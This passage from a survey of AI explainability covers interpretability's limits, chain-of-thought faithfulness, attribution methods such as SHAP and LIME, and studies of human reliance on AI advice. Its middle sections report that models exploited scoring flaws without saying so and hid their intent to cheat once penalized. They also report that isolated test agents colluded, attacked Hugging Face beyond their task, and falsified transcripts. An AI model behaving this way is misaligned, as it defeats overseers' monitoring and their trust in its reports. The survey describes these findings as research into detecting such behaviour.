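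Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies model internals, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He doubts that any current line of research, whether it examines internals or tests behavior, will show with high reliability that a very capable system is not deceptive. Methods for translating a model's internals introduce errors, and researchers can't tell whether the part they have failed to explain contains the deception. Nanda still values interpretability research as one safeguard among several.

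His team's experience supports this caution. In March 2025 it reported that internal features were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, the simpler tool that researchers had used to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. The gap was particularly clear for requests unlike those in the training examples. The team gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, a common method for finding internal features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explained that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, towards methods it could test on practical safety problems.

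Orgad and colleagues cite a similar comparison, AxBench, in which prompting and further training often steered models better than methods based on the models' internals. They also point out that much of the research explains how a model chooses a single next token, but people use models to write long answers.

These comparisons mostly concern tasks that researchers had already defined, such as detecting harmful requests. A probe for harmful requests will not find a goal that nobody has thought of. Lindsey and colleagues argue that thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that researchers can get one from reading a trace. Their hidden-goal experiment doesn't settle this, because they started with the right hypothesis. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is slightly closer to a real audit. They gave ordinary requests for code to a model that had learned to cheat on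 programming tasks. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began to respond, but showed almost none in an unaltered version. They counted words from a fixed list about deception, so they needed only to suspect deception in general, not to know how the model cheated.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest, since a method could detect most problems and still miss a skilled deceiver. Such a method would help an overseer find faults, but not certify that a model has none. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers declined to call their newest tool sufficient for monitoring, which is closer to Nanda's position than to Amodei's goal for 2027.

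### Whether models state what influenced them

A chain of thought is written in ordinary language, but it may not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with traces of its computation. For the square root of 0.64, the trace matched the calculation in the text. For the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of any real calculation.

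In another version of the cosine problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The trace showed the model working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The written steps were in the usual order, so a reader who didn't check the cosine would see nothing wrong.

Traces are too slow for large numbers of cases, so most researchers use hints instead:

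1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In an early experiment, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. Models that were given worked examples in which the right answer was always option A chose A more often on new questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The models' explanations almost never mentioned these influences.

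The models in that study were not trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two that were. The team added six kinds of hint to the questions, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a note saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The team also trained models on tasks with an exploitable flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

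The chain of thought can still be useful despite these low rates. A model can adopt a suggested option without any intermediate steps, so it has little need to mention the suggestion. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used hints that took several steps to apply, and the models nearly always wrote out those steps. This suggests that a chain of thought is more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple influence. That would be of limited help to an auditor checking whether an applicant's name affects a decision, because a model can use a name without any written reasoning.

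Gurnee and colleagues found another kind of omission. They took a question with no agreed answer and wrote the opening words of Sonnet 4.5's reply, committing it to the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the imposed option. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that internal activity can contain a sign of conflict that is missing from the text.

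Developers often care less about whether each explanation is complete than about whether a monitor can detect misbehavior from it, a property called monitorability. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors that could read a model's chain of thought did much better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning generally helped the monitors that could read it. But training can weaken this advantage. In an experiment that OpenAI reported in March 2025, a model penalized for writing about its intention to cheat learned to leave the intention out but kept cheating.

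In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Overseers therefore can't assume that rates measured on 2025 models apply to the newest ones.

### What METR could infer from the agents' reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a known security flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based largely on what the agents wrote. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at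 OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents' written reasoning explained behavior that would have been baffling from the actions alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to generate the data they were supposed to retrieve, which would have been enough to pass. They didn't use it, because they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had apparently not included such a check. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The transcripts also showed agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and joining it anyway.

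This is a favourable case for reading chains of thought. The agents were carrying out long, complicated plans and had to coordinate in writing, so they had good reason to spell out their thinking. The hint experiments suggest that simpler influences would be harder to see. A stated reason also doesn't prove what caused an action, though METR could compare many agents' reasoning with their messages and actions.

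The investigators could not understand some of the text, even though it was in English. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. They marked parts of some extracts as unclear. They never found out why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

The amount of text caused more trouble than its obscurity. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its automatic classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined them. The data was also missing a small fraction of the activity related to the attack.

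The agents had also falsified some of the records. They developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases METR saw were small, and it could follow the agents' research into the technique because they discussed it in writing. The 7% excludes any falsification that METR missed, which would be most likely where an agent wrote nothing about it.

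Readers of the published investigation have much less evidence than METR did. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty, and METR had to paraphrase others.

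## Highlighting features and stating reasons for a single decision

A loan applicant, or a doctor looking at a scan, gets a short explanation of one case. Few people affected by a decision will ever see the model's internal activity or its full written reasoning. The short explanation is often a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the decision. Software usually displays these numbers as highlighting. The alternative is a stated reason, such as "we refused the loan because your income is below £30,000".

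### Gradient maps for images

An image classifier calculates a score for each possible label, such as "bird", and its features are the values of the pixels. A program makes the simplest kind of highlighting, a gradient map, in three steps:

1. It runs the network on the image and takes the score S for one label.
2. For each pixel value x, it calculates the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is the rate at which S would change if x changed very slightly.
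3. It displays the pixels with the largest gradients most brightly.

If a model calculates S = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradients are 3 and 1 for every input, so highlighting by gradient makes the first feature brighter. In a deep network, the gradients vary from image to image and are often noisy. They can also be close to zero for a feature that matters if the score has levelled off.

Several variants try to fix these problems. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the main ones. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of the image. Gradient-times-input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns, so it highlights patches. Integrated gradients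 starts from a baseline image, often a black one, and adds up the gradients while turning it gradually into the real image:

IG = (x − x̄) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Here x̄ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image.

### LIME's local surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works without access to the inside of a model. It fits a simple surrogate around one case:

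1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give the copies most like the original the most weight.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the recorded outputs. The weights in this sum become the highlighting.

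The program chooses the sum g that minimises

L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ lists the parts it still has, f is the model's output, D is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts.

In one example, a classifier trained to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The high accuracy had hidden this serious fault in the data. Anyone could confirm the fault by counting words, so the discovery didn't depend on LIME's numbers being exactly right.

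Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that highlighting patches can't explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone is in every patch. They also acknowledge that if the model's output is very uneven even close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will match it well, although the program can measure and report the mismatch. They considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

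### Shapley values and the both-or-either problem

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies them to features. The share of feature j is

Φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of the other features

Here n is the number of features and |S| the number in the set S. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S take their values from this case and the others take theirs from a baseline, usually the training data. If the features switch from their baseline values to their real ones one at a time, in random order, the share of feature j is the average change in output when j switches. The shares add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the baseline. Twenty features form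 over a million sets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

Suppose a bank looks at two features, a steady job and a clean credit record. An applicant has both, and the baseline is a person with neither. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0:

| Order of switching | Approve if both hold | Approve if either holds |
|---|---|---|
| job, then record | job 0, record 1 | job 1, record 0 |
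| record, then job | record 0, job 1 | record 1, job 0 |
| average share | job ½, record ½ | job ½, record ½ |

The highlighting is the same under both rules, but losing the job would reverse the decision only under the first. The applicant can't tell from the shares which rule applies.

Gradients distinguish these two rules. To calculate them, one can write the rules as the smooth formulas xy and x + y − xy, where x and y are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For this applicant, both gradients are 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, so an applicant approved under the second rule would see no highlighting, as if neither feature mattered. Integrated gradients again gives ½ for both features under both rules. LIME's results depend on its settings. If the sum includes a constant and all four combinations of the features have equal weight, LIME also gives ½ in every case, but its results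 approach the gradients as the combination with two "no" values receives less weight.

None of these programs has made a mistake. The gradient measures how a small change in this applicant's data would affect the output, while the Shapley value measures how much each feature contributed to the difference between the output and the baseline. A reader who sees only coloured bars is unlikely to know which of the two they represent.

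One remedy is to credit groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting single features can fail even for very simple functions, and that crediting groups can succeed. In the bank's case, a program could report the job and the record as one group under the first rule and as two groups under the second.

### Maps that ignore what the network has learned

A highlighted bird on a photograph of a bird looks like a good explanation, but a program that merely traces outlines would produce much the same picture. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned:

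1. Make a map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer, and continue down until the network retains nothing it has learned.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with numerical measures of similarity.

In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images, so its maps should look very different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

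Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation maps, alone or combined with GradCAM, did not change however many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, but the signs, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, almost immediately became unrelated to those in the original map. Multiplying by the pixel values makes the image appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

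These results rule out guided backpropagation for finding faults in a model, since a developer could see the same map before and after breaking it, and for discovering which connection between images and labels a model has learned. The case against integrated gradients is weaker, because its numbers did change. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that some numerical measures separated maps that looked very similar. But overseers usually look at the picture, so differences that appear only in the numbers help them little.

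Some researchers have responded by repairing the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient-times-input and a related method so that the bird largely disappears from the map as the weights become random. Researchers still use the check on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image model designed to be easier to interpret and reports that the highlighting changed greatly once all the network's blocks were random.

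Passing this check doesn't show much, however, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

### Why an attribution can't show what a change would do

People often read a positive share as advice to increase a feature and a share of zero as proof that the model ignores it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither inference is safe in general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

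- It is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline.
- It is linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own effect.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. An example with a single feature shows why they fail. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on income alone. It gives a person earning £30,000 a score of 0.6, and the average score in the baseline is 0.4. Completeness forces income's share to be 0.2, the difference between the two scores. Around £30,000, the model's score could either rise or fall with income and the average could still be 0.4, because scores at incomes far from £30,000 can offset the change. The share is 0.2 either way, so it can't show the applicant whether a rise in salary would help.

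Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features. In a sufficiently rich class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, any share is compatible with any behaviour near the case. It follows that for any test based on the shares,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour, such as a falling score, in a model that has it. Specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent in a model that lacks it. Both are worst-case values over all models in the class. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

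Because training may not produce the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average results. For one very simple family of curves, the sign of a feature's share was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, including credit approvals and handwritten digits. On 20 cases per network, they used SHAP and integrated gradients to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods did little better than guessing in almost every experiment.

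On tables, simpler methods such as gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, scoring well above chance. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, but that part of the test was rather harsh because it judged individual pixels, while people look at whole regions. The results on tables are more worrying for SHAP because it is widely used on such data.

The theorem is therefore a good reason not to use SHAP or integrated gradients to advise a refused applicant, or to certify that a model ignores a forbidden feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of survival. Attributions are still reliable for linear models, and gradients are still reliable for sufficiently small changes.

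There is also a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than a rate L, the chance of finding such an effect with n random trials is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the effect of interest and δ the largest change to the feature. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. The cost grows quickly when features change together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. That is still quick for many models.

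### What one explanation reveals about a complex model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism beyond attributions. They begin with all the models that could have made a particular decision, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this smaller collection is less flexible, meaning that its models are less able to fit random answers. Their measure of flexibility is the Rademacher complexity:

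Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random cases, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and F is the collection of models. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no model in F that reaches it. The value is high if, for almost any pattern of random answers, some model in F can match it.

By this standard, SHAP values are not informative about a decision tree of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put any person in a tiny leaf of their own, so it can produce the required SHAP values and still treat any finite group of other people in any way. Collecting many uninformative explanations doesn't help, but SHAP values become informative if the tree's depth has a known limit.

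SHAP has a further weakness when features depend on one another. Suppose a model uses each applicant's monthly and annual salary. The two figures match in real records, but SHAP's usual version combines one applicant's monthly salary with another's annual salary, so its results depend on how the model treats combinations that no real applicant could have. If two models agree about every real applicant, SHAP can still highlight their features differently. An auditor therefore can't rely on SHAP alone when the organisation under audit controls the model, because the organisation could adjust how the model treats impossible combinations to make the highlighting look harmless.

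One might object to Günther and colleagues that an explanation of one decision need not reveal anything about other decisions. They answer that programs calculate these explanations by testing the model on other cases, and that nobody can properly judge a method from isolated explanations. Their answer is persuasive for an auditor, who wants to generalise, but less persuasive for an applicant. By their definition, learning that the bank would approve a slightly richer person is also uninformative about very deep trees, but it may be what a refused applicant needs to know.

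Günther and colleagues suggest two ways to make explanations informative. A developer can either show that the model is simple or changes smoothly, or supply an explanation that holds throughout a stated region around the case. Boumazouza and colleagues' 2026 image explanations take the second approach, since they come with a proof that covers a specified range of changes.

### Showing the rules that fired

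Expert systems gave reasons much more directly. When a user questioned a decision, the program could display the sequence of rules that had led to it, a method Michie calls trivial but quite effective.

A rule trace is a faithful explanation because it shows the rules that produced the decision. But like a path through a decision tree, it can include tests that made no difference to the result.

Shapiro developed Michie's proposal for an automatic commentary. The expert attaches a question to the start of each feature and subproblem, and an answer to each of its possible outcomes. The program prints these questions and answers as a dialogue while it runs.

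Shapiro illustrates this with a white king on g8 and pawn on a7, against a black king on c7 and rook on d4, with White to move. If the pawn becomes a queen on a8, the rook moves to d8 and attacks both king and queen. White can take the rook only by giving up the queen, because the black king guards d8. The full commentary contains 19 questions, such as whether White can capture the rook safely and whether the white king is in check. The first is whether White wins, and its answer comes only at the end.

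He tried two other arrangements. One puts the findings before the conclusions. The other, which is the shortest version, also omits tests that made no difference, leaving four facts and three conclusions. The conclusions are that Black has a double attack, that there is therefore a simple delay to the pawn, and that the position is therefore not won for White. Danny Kopec, the chess master who had helped to correct the rules, clearly preferred the shortest version and thought it would be fully adequate for an expert user. One expert's opinion of one position is slight evidence, but it agrees with the later finding that removing irrelevant details helps people work faster.

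The long version is better for finding faults because the short version may omit the faulty test. Shapiro used the commentary to remove the last 15 errors from his rook and pawn rules. An expert could see at a glance which feature had given a wrong answer, and Shapiro says that errors of similar subtlety had previously taken about twenty times as long to correct.

Some of that gain may have come from practice, since Shapiro knew the rules well by then. The commentary was also needed only to find the causes of errors that the complete table of results had already revealed.

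### Counterfactuals and anchors

A neural network has no readable rules to display, but a program can still produce reasons by running the network on altered cases. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "had your income been higher, we would have granted the loan". Ideally, the program finds the smallest one:

minimise ‖v‖ such that the decision for x + v differs from the decision for x

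Here x is the case, v is the change and ‖v‖ is the size of the change. Someone has to decide how to measure size, for example whether £2,000 of extra income is a smaller change than finding a guarantor.

Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the smallest change that reverses the decision, so it guarantees that no smaller change would do so. This makes it informative even about very complex models. A weak counterfactual is any case with the opposite decision. Practical programs search for a close case without proving that it is the closest, so they supply weak counterfactuals, which are informative only about simpler models.

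An anchor is a rule that describes a region around the case in which the model mostly makes the same decision. Two numbers describe its quality:

coverage = the probability that a random case satisfies the rule

precision = the probability that a case satisfying the rule gets the same decision

A perfect anchor has a precision of 1. It is close to a sufficient reason, but it can use ranges such as "income below £30,000", and its precision depends on which cases are likely to occur. Perfect anchors that cover a real share of cases are always informative, because they determine the decision throughout a region. Anchors with exceptions are not informative about trees of unlimited depth, because the exceptions could be anywhere in the region.

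### One refusal explained in several ways

Suppose a bank uses these rules:

1. If the applicant has a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the income is at least £30,000 and the debts are at most £10,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

The bank refuses an applicant who earns £28,000, owes £6,000 and has no guarantor. The baseline for the Shapley values is an approved applicant who earns £40,000, has the same debts and has a guarantor.

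| Explanation | Content | What the applicant learns about reversing the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | zero for income and debts | nothing, because a tiny change has no effect |
| Shapley values | income −½, guarantor −½, debts 0 | income and the guarantor matter, but one change might or might not be enough |
| Rule trace | no guarantor, income below £30,000, so refuse | which tests the application failed |
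| Counterfactual | with an income of £30,000, approve | one change that is enough |
| Perfect anchor | no guarantor and income below £30,000, so refuse | at least one of the two has to change |

The Shapley values would be the same at a stricter bank that demanded both a guarantor and a good income, even though this applicant would need two changes there. They also depend on the approved person used as the baseline. If that person had no guarantor either, income would receive the whole share of −1 and the guarantor 0, and the applicant might never think of finding one. LIME's result depends on the width of its neighbourhood. If it sampled only incomes within £1,000 of the applicant's, none would reach £30,000 and income would appear irrelevant.

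An anchor with exceptions can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that 300 of the bank's last 1,000 applicants earned less than £30,000, and that 240 of them had no guarantor. The rule "income below £30,000, so refuse" has a coverage of 30% and a precision of 80%. It is shorter than the perfect anchor, which has a coverage of 24%, but it doesn't show that a guarantor would be enough for approval.

The counterfactual is the most useful explanation for this applicant, but it assumes that nothing else changes. If the applicant borrowed £5,000 to buy a car to get to a better-paid job, their debts would rise to £11,000 and the bank would refuse the loan again. None of the explanations in the table mentions the limit on debts. Even the trace omits it if the program tests income first and stops when that test fails.

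A developer would learn most from the trace, which shows which rule to change if the refusal was a mistake. An auditor would probably prefer the perfect anchor, because it commits the bank to treating a whole group alike, and a single approved applicant from that group would refute it. The applicant can test the counterfactual by asking the bank to run the application again with an income of £30,000. A share of −½ does not predict what the bank would do with any other application.

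## Whether explanations help users and managers

At the Hoogovens steel mill in the Netherlands, output fell in 1975 because operators who did not fully understand the new automated controls intervened too late. *The Creative Computer* (Michie, 1984) describes how consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the design of the controls linking operators and machine. The operators had become so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control stations unmanned.

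The consultants recommended displays that would help operators understand the automation's decisions and, as Shapiro reports, predict its performance. But the new design also enclosed the path of the steel, so the operators couldn't see the material they were working on. Neither account describes a trial of better displays, so the case doesn't show how much explanations alone would have helped.

More information can also make matters worse. When a valve failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes. According to a committee that studied the human factors, the operators faced so many displays, warning lights and print-outs that they could not work out what was wrong or what to do. An explanation therefore has to be judged by whether it makes users more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and whether it makes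 managers better at deciding where to use the system.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Users over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong answers and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Under-reliance is a particular risk when a system outperforms its users, because good decisions can look like faults. At a conference in 1977, two international chess masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played with a queen against a rook while Ken Thompson's endgame table defended. They never won, although every position was winning for them. Players learn to keep the king and rook together when defending this endgame, but the table repeatedly separated them. Michie imagines two supervisors who see an automated factory or transport system do something equally strange and, without an explanation, can't tell whether it has malfunctioned.

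For a yes-no decision, the effect of both kinds of mistake on accuracy is

team accuracy = a r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Here a is the share of cases in which the system is right, r is the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and w is the share of its wrong answers that the user accepts. Suppose a is 80%, r is 95%, and w is 60%. The team is then right in 76% + 8% = 84% of cases. If an explanation raises r to 97% and w to 70%, accuracy falls slightly, to 83.6%. Since this system is right four times as often as it is wrong, an explanation lowers the team's accuracy whenever w rises more than four times as much as r.

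A user who accepts every answer is exactly as accurate as the system. If the system alone is more accurate than the user and system together, an explanation can therefore improve their combined accuracy just by making the user agree with the system more often, even if the user is no better at spotting its mistakes.

### Experiments with equally accurate people and AI

This possibility affects much of the early evidence in favour of explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI would usually have done better still without them:

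| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so blindly following it was unlikely to be the best strategy and each could correct the other. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The explanations for the reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer, while those for the logic questions were short written arguments. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts, and a comparison group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

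In every condition with AI help, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. But explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than just showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

A pilot study suggests why. Three groups of 50 people judged beer reviews. One group saw only the model's answer and confidence, another also saw highlighting of the text that supported the predicted sentiment, and the third saw highlighting for both sentiments in different colours. One-sided highlighting made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and two-sided highlighting had the same effect, but weaker. In one review, a reader who looked only at the highlighted opening sentence could easily have missed the negative ending. Such highlighting may correctly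 show which words influenced the model while drawing attention away from the words that contradict its answer.

The written arguments are more like what language models now produce than the other explanations are, but people can ask a language model follow-up questions, which these participants could not do. The tasks also required no special training, and an expert might recognise a bad reason more easily.

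### Readable models and unusual apartments

An organisation can also show users the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether this helps in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, the rounded predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

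In the main experiment, with 1,250 people, participants went through these steps for each apartment:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

Another group made estimates without a model. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate was $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. The model could not account for how unusual this combination was.

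People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not make better decisions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who did not.

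The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights made larger errors on it than people who saw only the predictions, and those with no model did better than those with one. The same pattern appeared when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels, so unfamiliarity with Manhattan prices doesn't explain it.

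Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were studying the weights failed to notice the unusual number of bathrooms. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. People who understood the model could guess its inflated price in step 1, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out step 1. Visible weights still made people worse at correcting the model, so the guesses can't be the whole cause. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, people who saw the weights no longer differed significantly from people who did not, which is good evidence that attention was the main problem.

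The experiments show that a person can predict a model's answers well and still fail to notice when the model is wrong. Research on reading rules often tests whether people can make such predictions, but these tests are a poor substitute for testing the decisions people make with the model's help. The experiments used laypeople, one kind of model and very few unusual apartments, so they don't show that readable models generally make users worse at finding mistakes.

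### Doctors with good and biased advice

Doctors have the specialist knowledge that these participants lacked. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states were randomly assigned to see AI predictions with or without explanations. Each clinician reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that two cases came without AI predictions, six with them, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate.

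Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not reduce the harm. This matters for policy because regulators had recommended explanations to help clinicians catch a model's errors.

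The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with unaided diagnosis. The comparison between clinicians with and without explanations doesn't have this problem, because the study assigned explanations at random. A more important limitation is that the explanations marked parts of an image, and other kinds might work better. Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that much work remains before explanations can show clinicians, in a way they understand, why a model makes a decision.

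Highlighting also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts among the more reliable in its field. The surgeons read 25 brain scans unaided with 82.5% accuracy. They then read them again with an AI's prediction, which raised their accuracy to 87.7%, and a third time with a highlighted image as well, which raised it to 88.5%. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could have come from another look at the scans, since the highlighted image always came last.

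Some studies do report that explanations improve medical decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such a gain, but it used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. It could therefore measure r but not w in the formula above, and an explanation that made people accept all advice would have looked ideal. The paper acknowledges that results might differ with wrong advice.

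Ratings of trust have the same weakness. The medical imaging review describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual explanations reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw LIME or another form of highlighting. More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it, and people can report more trust without having learned when to disagree with the system.

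### Ways to reduce over-reliance

One way to reduce over-reliance is to ask users for their own judgement before they see the system's. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that they would have help. They then saw the predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the prediction:

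weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-feature model as to the hidden eight-feature one, and to predictions labelled as a human expert's.

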